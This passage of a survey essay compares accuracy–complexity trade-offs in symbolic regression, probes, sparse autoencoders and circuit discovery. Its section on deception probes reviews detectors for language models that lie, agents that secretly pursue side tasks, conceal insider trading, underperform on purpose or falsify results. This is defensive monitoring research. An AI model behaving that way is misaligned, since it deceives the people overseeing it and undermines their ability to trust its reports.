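The Friedmann equation fits both datasets better than the winning formula, by about 1.1 and 4.3 nats. But it takes 8.2 and 9.3 more nats to state, so its totals are 7.12 and 4.91 nats higher. Its structure takes many nats to state partly because the search wrote *x*³ as *x* × *x* × *x*, which gives the equation nine nodes. A version with a power symbol has seven nodes, but its total is only slightly lower.

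If the code lengths represent prior probabilities, these margins make the simpler formulas about 1,240 and 136 times as probable as the Friedmann equation. Desmond still considers the data too limited to rule the equation out.

To check how much data the method would need, Bartlett and colleagues generated artificial galaxy measurements from the Friedmann equation. With errors of about 20%, as in the real data, the method needed roughly 1,000 measurements before the true equation had the shortest description. With errors of 5% or less, ten measurements were enough. This check is useful for any selection rule because it shows when the rule would reject an explanation known to be correct.

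The case also shows why the true equation may be missing from a front. When Bartlett and colleagues ranked formulas by fit alone, even a more flexible Friedmann equation, whose exponent can vary, came 829th on the galaxy data and 202nd on the supernova data. They conclude that researchers should also look at formulas off the front.

### Testing the selection criteria

Statisticians have older criteria for choosing between models. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both add a penalty for each fitted constant:

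AIC = −2 log 𝓛 + 2*p*

BIC = −2 log 𝓛 + *p* log *N*

Here *p* is the number of constants and *N* is the number of data points. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. With 100 data points, each constant adds 2 to the AIC and 4.6 to the BIC. Neither criterion accounts for structure, so a formula with two constants gets the same penalty whether it has five nodes or fifty.

In *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026) tested these criteria on seven known functions. For each function, they generated 100 data points with added noise, then made rival formulas by replacing a random part of the true formula with a random expression and fitting the constants. They kept a rival only if its error on the 100 points was lower than the true formula's, and continued until they had 100 rivals. Finally, they recorded where the true formula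 first appeared in each criterion's ranking.

| Criterion | Mean rank of the true formula | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 5.14 | 2 | 8 |
| BIC | 6.00 | 2 | 11 |
| AIC with a small-sample correction | 7.42 | 4 | 12 |
| AIC | 8.85 | 4 | 15 |
| Bootstrap estimate of prediction error | 31.71 | 7 | 74 |
| Training error | 61.71 | 21 | 91 |

Training error was bound to rank the true formula poorly, since the researchers had chosen rivals with lower training error. BIC ranked the true formula higher than description length did on four of the seven functions, and the formula's median rank was 5 under BIC and 6 under description length. These differences are too small to mean much.

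No criterion ranked the true formula first for any of the functions, but the top eight formulas by description length always included it. This is good evidence for publishing several candidates, although a strict front might still leave out the true formula if another of the same size fitted slightly better.

Soltani and colleagues also tested under favourable conditions, using a single noise level and giving the likelihood-based criteria its exact value, which scientists with real data rarely know. They contrast their results with those of Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), who compared training error, AIC, BIC, description length and PySR's score on formulas from genetic searches of 20 real datasets. No criterion was reliable on all of them. Criteria that emphasised accuracy often selected overfitted formulas, and those that emphasised simplicity selected formulas that missed real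 patterns.

Soltani and colleagues suggest that the criteria may rest on wrong assumptions about the noise in the real datasets, or that the difference may come from the two ways of generating candidates. Until the cause is known, the case for any automatic method of choosing an equation is much stronger on artificial problems than on real ones.

### What interpretability can borrow

The easiest practice to adopt is reporting a table like PySR's. A paper on circuits could list the best circuit found at each size with its accuracy, mark the preferred one, and state the rule used to choose it. Behmer and colleagues' results suggest adding a column for a second test of accuracy, such as the effect of interventions.

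Interpretability researchers could also test their search methods on problems small enough to search exhaustively. Bartlett and colleagues argue that if a random search misses the true front among simple formulas, its results for complex ones probably can't be trusted. Researchers could run the same test on a circuit-finding program, using a network small enough to check every subcircuit. Failure would be a clear warning about using the program on a language model, although passing would not prove that it works there.

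GPT-2 small's graph has 32,491 edges, which form about 4 × 10³⁸ different sets of ten edges, compared with 134,234 distinct formulas of up to ten nodes. For a network this large, researchers can only repeat the search and report how much the front moves. They should also state the maximum size they allowed in the search, since a front still improving at that size has not levelled off.

The statistical criteria are harder to transfer to interpretability. AIC, BIC and Desmond's formula all need a likelihood, which these studies derive from a model of measurement noise, and a network's outputs contain no such noise. Bartlett and colleagues also had no likelihood to calculate for the bell-curve data, so they compared programs by mean squared error. An interpretability researcher could still define a likelihood from an explanation's predicted probabilities, but would have to justify that choice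 and the number of inputs.

Node counts don't carry over directly to interpretability either. A formula contains everything a reader needs to calculate its output, so two formulas with the same symbols and the same number of nodes are roughly comparable. But a reader can't calculate an output from a list of 50 edges alone, and one edge may carry a much more complicated signal than another.

Equations can describe parts of a neural network directly. *SymTorch* (2026) introduces software that distils networks into equations and chooses among them using PySR's score. Using equations makes complexity easier to compare, but the score rewards only the match between an equation's output and the target. As with the two XOR recipes, researchers would have to test the intermediate steps separately.

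## Probes and learned features

Probes and learned features describe what a network's activations contain, rather than how the network computes its output. Researchers in both areas have measured accuracy against complexity for years. In 2020, a group studying probes proposed publishing the whole frontier, and researchers who train dictionaries of features routinely plot one. Even so, most papers report a single answer for what a probe has found or what a feature means.

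### How a probe can learn the property itself

Suppose a probe predicts from a network's activations whether each word is a noun or a verb, and gets 97% of them right. The network may have computed the part of speech, or the activations may only identify the word, and the probe may have learned from its training labels which words are usually nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve everything about the input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from them. Flexible alignment maps create the same problem in causal abstraction.

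Hewitt and Liang's answer was to measure how much a probe can memorise. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model, and the task of giving each word in English sentences one of 45 part-of-speech labels. For a control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might have label 17 in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

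selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which uses random labels. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered real-task accuracy only to 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6.

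Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0).

Subtracting one accuracy from the other gives a point on the control task the same weight as a point on the real one, and nothing in the method justifies equal weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the control is a poor imitation of a language task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible control probe simply memorises the vocabulary.

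### Counting the bits a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied the two-part code to probes. The receiver has the activations and needs the labels. The message includes the probe that predicts them, so it is long when the probe has to memorise a lot.

They measured the length of this message in two ways. The variational code includes the probe's weights in the message and uses fewer bits for weights that need less precision. The online code avoids sending the weights by having the sender and receiver train identical probes. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, both sides train on those labels, and the sender uses the trained probe to encode the next batch. Both sides then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until the receiver has all the labels. The message is short if the probe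 learns the task from a few examples.

The table shows results for a probe with two hidden layers. Lengths are in kilobits under the variational code. Layer 0 holds ELMo's representation of each word without context from the sentence.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, control labels | Length, real labels | Length, control labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
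| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but describing the random labels takes far more bits. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe settings. The probe was more accurate on the random labels in eight of them, but the description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten. The variational code also pruned the probe during training. At layer 1, the hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real labels, but only to 272 and 260 for the random labels.

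Using description length thus makes the result depend much less on the size of probe the researcher chose. But the total is still one number and, like any two-part sum, it depends on the number of inputs, here about 950,000 labelled words. Voita and Titov also plot the bits for the probe and the bits for its errors separately, which places one probe on an accuracy–complexity plot but doesn't show other probes.

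### Pareto probing

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers should publish the accuracy–complexity frontier instead of looking for the right probe. Choosing the most accurate probe mostly reveals what the sentence contains, because activations that preserve the sentence preserve all its properties. Choosing the simplest probe gives absurd results, because the best input for a very simple probe is often a code that just identifies the word.

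They measured a linear probe's complexity by its rank, which is the number of independent directions it reads, and by its nuclear norm, which measures the size of its weights. For probes with hidden layers, they shuffled the training labels and recorded the share the probe could memorise. This measure needs no assumption about which weights are plausible and can compare probes of different designs. For each combination of language, task and word representation, they trained 100 linear probes and 50 probes with up to five hidden layers.

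Two representations that ignore context, fastText's fixed word vectors and a code that only identifies the word, beat those of the language model BERT on part-of-speech labelling in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. They did so at every level of probe complexity, as measured by nuclear norm. In English, the identity code did best with simple probes and the language model ALBERT did best with complex ones, so the winner in a study that used only one probe would have depended on that probe's complexity.

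Pimentel and colleagues attributed the result to the task rather than concluding that BERT knows less grammar than a list of words. Looking up each word's label in a dictionary already gives 72% to 87% accuracy, depending on the language. They therefore turned to dependency parsing, which requires working out how all the words in a sentence relate to one another. In English, the area under the frontier for this task was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. BERT also led in three of the other four languages, but in Marathi fastText led 0.27 to 0.25. They advise against publishing these areas without the curves, since that would reduce the result to a single number again.

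### Probes for deception

Much recent work on probes aims to detect when a language model is lying. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one, where chance is 0.5. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for linear probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025).

Many of these studies vary almost everything except the probe's complexity. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 linear probes, varying the instructions, the training facts, the layer and the words each probe read. The instructions that told the model to be honest or deceptive during training accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and no other factor accounted for more than 3%. This suggests that for deception the training examples matter more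 than the design of the probe, although a study of only linear probes cannot test that.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared several probe designs, training them on one collection of lies and testing them on four other kinds. Averaged over the four tests and two layers, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.47, and a more flexible probe that also uses products of activations had 0.42. A linear probe trained on half of each test set reached 0.93 on the other half, though it read the model's activations after a follow-up question. The activations contained a usable signal, but making the probe more complex did not help it find that signal when it was trained on a different kind of lie.

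Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, found more benefit from complexity. They trained four designs on about 153,000 examples and used them to catch AI agents secretly pursuing a side task. On most of the larger models, the four AUROCs were within 0.05 of one another. On Kimi K3 they were further apart:

| Probe | Activations it reads | AUROC on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | one position, several layers scored separately | 0.89 |
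| One hidden layer | the same | 0.94 |
| Covariance-based, medium capacity | many positions and layers together | 0.98 |
| Small transformer, high capacity | many positions and layers together | 0.98 |

The step from 0.89 to 0.94 comes from the probe's capacity, since both probes use the same activations. The step to 0.98 involves both a different design and more input. At two decimal places, the medium-sized probe dominates the transformer. Hollinsworth and colleagues do not present a frontier, but they list the parameter counts in an appendix, so a reader could assemble a rough one.

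A simpler probe can also be more accurate on new material. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained linear probes on role-played deception and tested them on other domains. A probe that read all the activations in one layer had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes restricted to about 15 directions reached 0.929 and 0.832. A search chose those directions using labelled examples from the test domains, so these figures are upper limits. When a language model chose 19 directions from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without test labels, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662.

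Developers who run probes on live systems do plot frontiers, but they use running cost instead of complexity. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) plot the error of monitors for cyberattack requests against the cost of running them. Their chosen probe did better than a language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Three of the plotted probes cost almost the same to run, so running cost is a poor measure of their complexity.

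Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, come closer to a frontier of complexity. Their probe is a polynomial:

score = *w*₀ + Σ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ + Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ + …

Here the *z*ᵢ are activations and the *w* terms are learned weights. Training adds one order of terms at a time and freezes the earlier ones, so stopping after the first-order terms gives an ordinary linear probe. This produces a series of nested probes, and users can see how much each added order improves the detection of harmful prompts. On some models, the polynomial was up to 10% more accurate than the linear probe for particular categories of prompt. Oldfield and colleagues present the series as a way to save computation, but it could also show how complex a probe has to be to find a property.

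### What recent probe scores leave out

Control tasks are still in use and still catch errors. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a probe with hidden layers seemed to recover the answers to a task about the colours of objects in all six models tested, with the right answer among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time. But it matched control labels at least as often (88% to 99%), so the result was not evidence that the models' activations held the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether its probes succeed just by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning an activation came from. It compares each probe with a control in which labels are shuffled among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes in its main results beat their controls.

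A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the false-alarm rates a developer would use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when they allowed them on 1%. A frontier for monitoring should therefore measure accuracy at a stated false-alarm rate.

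Some ambiguity about what a probe detects can remain at any complexity and any score. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers probes trained only on examples where a model follows instructions to answer truthfully. In these examples, the true answer is always the answer the model was told to give, so a "truth probe" and a "prescribed answer probe" have the same labels and end up with identical weights. On deceptive examples, where the two answers differ, their AUROCs must add up to 1. At the final layer, probes trained on a mixture of truthful and deceptive examples reached 1.000, while those trained only on truthful examples scored near zero. Measuring the probe's size could not have revealed the problem, because both interpretations apply to the same probe.

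### Sparse autoencoders and their curves

A probe starts from a property the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder, the usual tool for sparse dictionary learning, finds features without being given any labels. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, review 138 studies and give the standard form. An encoder turns the activations *h* into feature values *z*, and a decoder uses those values to rebuild the activations:

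rebuilt activations = *b* + *Dz*

training loss = average of ‖*h* − *b* − *Dz*‖² + *λ*Ω(*z*)

The columns of *D* are the feature directions, *b* is a constant, and Ω is a penalty that grows as more features become active. Raising *λ* leaves fewer features active but usually makes the rebuilt activations less accurate. Some versions keep only the *K* largest feature values instead of using a penalty.

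Researchers who train autoencoders at several values of *λ* or *K* can plot reconstruction error against the average number of active features. These curves became routine because researchers have to choose *λ* or *K* anyway, and a computer can calculate both quantities without human judgement. The feature count also means much the same thing in every paper, so researchers can show that a new method's curve lies below an older one's. Circuit researchers don't have a shared setting to vary or a shared unit for measuring complexity.

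The curves don't show whether an autoencoder has learned the true features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features. An autoencoder that kept 20 values recovered 98.4% of the features, while one that kept 50 recovered only 23.4%. Keeping more values normally makes it easier to reconstruct the activations, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction could have picked the worse autoencoder.

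### Why a feature's meaning is still one story

After training, a person or a language model usually looks at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and writes a label, such as "legal language". No setting produces a series of labels from short to long, training doesn't score a label's accuracy, and a long list of exceptions would make the dictionary hard to use. So a paper gives one label per feature, even if it has a full curve for the dictionary.

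Feature labels could also be reported as a frontier. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a description as a hypothesis that predicts which new inputs will activate the feature. In a hypothetical example, "legal language" might predict activation correctly for 70% of held-out passages, "contract clauses" for 80%, and "clauses that limit liability, except in headings" for 90%. Readers could then see how much detail the short label omits. They would still need tests on similar features, because one description can fit several unrelated features.

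The dictionary can make a short label misleading. In feature absorption, a specialised feature activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. A feature labelled "animals" might stay inactive for dogs because a "dog" feature already carries that information. The inactivity of the "animals" feature then doesn't mean that the network has failed to represent an animal.

Different claims about a feature also need different evidence. This table condenses the standards that Lamsiyah and colleagues propose:

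| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The description is correct | It fits selected inputs that activate the feature | It separates the feature from similar ones and survives counterexamples |
| The feature predicts a property | The two correlate in the training data | Predictions hold on new data, after checks for confounding and leaked labels |
| The network uses the feature | Behaviour changes after an uncontrolled edit | Edits control for reconstruction error and test other pathways |

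The last row matters because an autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly. If a researcher changes a feature from *z* to *z′* and inserts *b* + *Dz′* into the network, the edit also deletes everything the autoencoder missed. Inserting *h* + *D*(*z′* − *z*) changes only the feature and keeps what the autoencoder missed. Even then, the edited activations may be unlike any the network normally produces.

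The survey finds mixed evidence for the usefulness of these features. On a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, the best method using ordinary activations scored 84.5 and the comparable method using autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two used different layers, so the features may not explain the whole gap. In several settings, features from randomly initialised language models had aggregate interpretability scores similar to those from trained ones. Moustafa and colleagues found no clear gain from autoencoder features in detecting deception. Across their four tests, logistic regression averaged 0.50 on ordinary activations and 0.48 on autoencoder features from the same model.

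Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a supervised probe when the property is already known. They see a stronger case for autoencoders when researchers want a reusable set of features for exploring many questions. This reading of the results so far is reasonable, and it means that a good trade-off curve is not enough to show that a network computes with the features on that curve.

### Choosing a dictionary by its description length

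Counting active features rewards very large dictionaries, because a larger dictionary can have a more specialised entry for each input. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, count bits instead. A sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each input, states which features are active and how strongly. With *L*₀ active features from a dictionary of *D*, and *B* bits for each value, the cost has an upper limit of about:

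bits per input = *L*₀ × (*B* + log₂ *D*)

The log₂ *D* term is the number of bits needed to specify which feature is active, and it rises with the size of the dictionary. A published autoencoder for GPT-2 has about 65 active features out of 25,000. At 7 bits per value, it needs 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the model's 768 activations directly. At the sparse extreme, a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would need only one active feature. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but they multiply two terms that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the autoencoder needs, but by a much smaller margin. The autoencoder also loses some information, capturing 93% of the variance, while the other two codes lose none.

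These figures leave out the bits needed to send the decoder, which the sender can spread over a large dataset. At 8 bits per weight, the GPT-2 decoder takes about 154 million bits, and using it saves that many bits over the direct code after roughly 39,000 tokens. The decoder for the sparse extreme would need an entry for every possible sequence, so no real dataset could save enough bits to offset its size.

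Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They compared autoencoders that had the same reconstruction error but different widths and numbers of active features. The sparsest autoencoder had features that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the least sparse had features that looked like small fragments. The autoencoder with the shortest description fell between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Choosing the sparsest autoencoder would have selected the memorised digits instead.

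Description length also gives a rule for when to split features. Suppose two features, A and B, are each active on 10% of inputs. The dictionary could keep these two, or it could have three that never overlap: "A only", "B only" and "both". Here is an invented example that adds up the average bits needed to say whether each feature is active:

| How often A and B occur together | Two features: average active | Two features: bits | Three features: average active | Three features: bits |
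|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (unrelated) | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% of inputs (closely related) | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

Using three features gives a sparser representation in both rows, but it shortens the description length only when A and B usually occur together. In that case, the combination is arguably a concept of its own.

Repeating the search at several permitted levels of error would give a frontier with complexity measured in bits, which would include the width that the usual curve omits. The MNIST results cover one level of error, and the judgement that strokes are the more interpretable features is based on visual inspection.

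### Splitting up the weights

Autoencoders divide a network's activations into parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, divide its weights instead, with a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component is a full set of weights for the network, mostly close to zero, and a component can extend over several layers. Training has three aims:

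- The components should add up to the network's original weights. Braun and colleagues call this faithfulness, and it is stricter than matching outputs, since different weights can produce the same behaviour.
- Each input should need as few components as possible. The method estimates how much each component affects the output, keeps only the top few, and trains them to reproduce the network's output without the rest.
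- Each component should be simple, which means that it involves few layers and that its weight matrices have low rank.

Components must be simple because otherwise a single component containing the whole network would add up perfectly, and every input would need only that one. Penalizing rank discourages this solution. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has about 2.4 million weights, but if its rank is one, 3,840 numbers are enough to specify it. As with description-length autoencoders, the size of the active parts matters as well as their number.

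Braun and colleagues tested the method on three small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One stored more features than it had neurons, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and a third spread such functions over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms in all three, with small errors. They say it must need less compute and be less sensitive to its settings before it can work on large models. Those settings include the number of components to keep and the weight given to simplicity, so varying them systematically would give an accuracy–complexity frontier.

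### Neurons as the unit of explanation

Dictionaries and weight components are both based on the assumption that individual neurons are poor units of explanation. Braun and colleagues state the usual view that a network's mechanisms do not generally line up with single neurons. On this view, a neuron-by-neuron description would be accurate but far too long. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that about nine in ten neurons in one open language model have a single main function if positive and negative activations count as separate units. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

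If these findings hold more widely, they change which explanations count as simple. In an invented example, one explanation of a GPT-2 layer uses 20 features from a dictionary of 25,000, and another uses 50 of the layer's 3,072 neurons. The feature explanation has fewer units and also takes fewer bits, about 292 to name the features compared with about 629 to name the neurons and their signs. But a reader who has only the network also needs the dictionary, which takes another 154 million bits. Using features would save that many bits only after more than 450,000 such explanations. If the reader already has the dictionary, the feature explanation is simpler.

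The neuron results do not remove the need for larger units. Even if each neuron has one job, the network can spread a single concept over hundreds of neurons, so a list of them would be long even if every entry were easy to understand. Cammarata's figure is also an estimate for one model, and a neuron with a "main job" may have smaller ones that an explanation would have to ignore or list. Researchers could settle part of the dispute by plotting both kinds of explanation for the same behaviour, using the same accuracy test and reporting the dictionary's complexity separately.

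## Circuits of different sizes

In most methods for finding circuits, researchers rank every connection in a network before choosing how many to keep. The ranking gives a circuit of every size, so they could plot accuracy against size with little extra work. Most papers instead report one circuit, from a single cut-off.

### From a ranking to a curve

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual procedure for finding a circuit. Researchers collect prompts for a task, score every edge on each prompt and average the scores. They then add edges, starting with the highest-scoring, until the circuit reaches a target faithfulness on held-out prompts, generally at least 80%.

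The most direct way to score an edge is to replace its signal with the signal from a counterfactual prompt, usually a similar prompt with a different right answer, and see how much the output changes. This takes one run per edge, and GPT-2 small has 32,491. A faster method, attribution patching, estimates all the effects from a handful of runs:

estimated effect = (signal on the original prompt − signal on the counterfactual prompt) × slope

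The slope is how fast the output changes as the input to the receiving component changes. A slope measured at one point can be misleading, so a common refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the two prompts.

Stopping at 60% or 95% faithfulness instead of 80% would give a smaller or larger circuit from the same list. Testing the circuit at each size produces a curve, but it is only a lower limit on the frontier because each circuit on it contains all the smaller ones. The best 50-edge circuit need not contain the best 10-edge circuit.

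Scoring components one at a time can also put them in the wrong order. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) shows this in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over when the main name-copying heads are disabled. Disabling the main heads therefore changes the output little, and they score 0.14 while the backups score 0.74. When the team froze later components at their normal values to prevent this compensation, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. A ranking based on the first pair of scores would put the backups into the smallest circuits and leave out the heads that normally copy the name.

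Researchers also have to decide how to rank edges that push the network towards the wrong answer, because ranking the same scores differently produces a different curve. If they rank by signed score, these edges come last, and the small circuits tend to perform the task well. If they rank by magnitude, harmful edges with large effects come early, and the circuits should behave more like the network, including when it makes mistakes.

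### Scoring a whole curve

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, score a method on its whole curve so that the choice of cut-off does not affect the comparison. They define a circuit's faithfulness as:

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m* is the logit difference, *C* is the circuit, *N* is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the ablated network, and 1 means it prefers the right answer as strongly as the full network does. Two scores then summarise the curve, where *C*ₖ is the circuit that contains a share *k* of the edges:

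integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫₀¹ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*

integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*

A higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0. The benchmark estimates both from circuits of ten sizes, interpolating linearly between them. It counts a component as all its outgoing edges, and each of its *d* neurons as 1/*d* of those edges, so that different units can be put on one axis.

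The spacing of the ten sizes determines how much each one counts. This table shows the weights, with invented results for two methods:

| Share of edges | Weight in the score | Faithfulness, method P | Faithfulness, method Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.0075 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
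| 10% | 0.075 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

Both methods have a CPR of 0.92 and a CMD of 0.08. Yet with 1% of the edges, P's circuit has a faithfulness of 0.70 and Q's has 0.05. P is the better choice for someone who wants a small circuit, and Q is better if a fifth of the network is acceptable.

The three largest sizes account for 85% of the weight, and the four smallest account for 1.4%. In GPT-2 small, 1% of the edges is about 325, which is already a lot for a person to read. The full network matches itself by definition, so it contributes 0.25 to every CPR. This explains why random rankings score between 0.25 and 0.32 in Mueller and colleagues' results, and it means that a method scoring 0.26 has found almost nothing.

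Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a real case in which the weighting changes which curve scores better. On subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one curve rose early, while another rose late and then exceeded the network's own performance. The late curve did better on both CPR and CMD. The early curve did better on the team's alternative, the circuit recognition score, which measures area with circuit size on a logarithmic scale. The team developed this score together with a discovery method that does well on it, and choosing a logarithmic scale is also a judgement about how much small circuits matter. Publishing the curve would let readers make that judgement themselves.

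CPR also has no upper limit, because a circuit can give the right answer a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full network does. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B, one method that scores neurons had the highest CPR, 1.87. Its CMD was 0.33, compared with 0.09 for the method with the best CMD. A method's CPR and CMD describe different circuits, and so different curves, because Mueller and colleagues ranked components by signed score for CPR and by magnitude for CMD.

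CMD also has a weakness. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that methods which correctly find components with strong negative effects will add them early. This lowers the faithfulness of their small circuits and worsens their CMD.

In a later competition on the same benchmark, different methods led on CMD and CPR. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that filtering out edges with inconsistent effects did especially well on CMD, while averaging several rankings did best on CPR. Entrants had to submit circuits at nine sizes, or scores from which the organisers could build them, so the organisers had a curve for every entry. Their results tables, however, give one number per curve.

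A good curve does not guarantee that a method has found the right edges. Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to contain a known circuit for indirect object identification, then tested how well each method distinguished the circuit's edges from the rest. Scoring edges by direct replacement gave an AUROC of 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking. On the same task in GPT-2 small, the same method had a CMD of 0.02, the best in the table. The two models differ, so the method may suit one better than the other. Researchers can run this check only on models whose circuit they already know.

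### How the choice of ablation moves the score

The benchmark fixes the ablation for every entrant, which is necessary because earlier work on circuits used different procedures. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven papers on circuits and found that no two used the same procedure. The papers differed in six choices: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or connections, what to put in their place, which word positions to ablate, whether to remove or restore the original signal, and whether to do this inside or outside the circuit.

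Wang and colleagues had found that their circuit for indirect object identification recovered 87% of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues then retested it. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score considerably. When they ablated edges at specific word positions, which best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it, the median was well over 100%. Replacing signals with those from another prompt usually gave lower scores than replacing them with an average, and ablating every word position lowered the scores further. Across these variations, scores ranged from below zero to above 100%.

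A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores on the same circuit.

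Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that overshoots on some prompts and fails on others can average near 100% even if it matches the network on few of them. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

Whether an edge belongs in a circuit can depend on the ablation used to test it. In a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, one edge carries only information about word positions. This information is the same for every input, so replacing the edge's signal with one from another input has no effect, and the edge does not belong in the circuit under that test. Setting the signal to zero destroys the position information, so under that test the edge does belong. Which result is right depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task. Frontiers that use different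 ablations therefore measure different tasks, even when the prompts are identical.

### What happens to one claim across 15,840 analyses

Mahale varied many of these choices together to see how often they change the conclusion. He combined settings, all taken from published software, for the discovery method, the ablation, the source of replacement signals, the faithfulness metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. One of the seven discovery methods crashed on the software's own standard task, leaving 15,840 combinations, all for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small.

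In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold. Fixed computer code turned each of the other 7,561 circuits into a statement about which layers are mainly responsible for the behaviour and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale designed these statements to resemble the technical documentation that European law requires for some AI systems. If *n*ᵢ combinations out of *N* give statement *i*, the chance that two randomly chosen combinations disagree is:

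disagreement = 1 − Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

This gives the 73.2% reported earlier. The most common of the nine statements, that a distributed circuit in the early layers is responsible for the behaviour, came from 41.1% of combinations. The next most common, that a sparse circuit in the late layers is responsible, came from 28.5%. Standardising the faithfulness metric reduced disagreement more than standardising any other single setting, but only to 59.4%.

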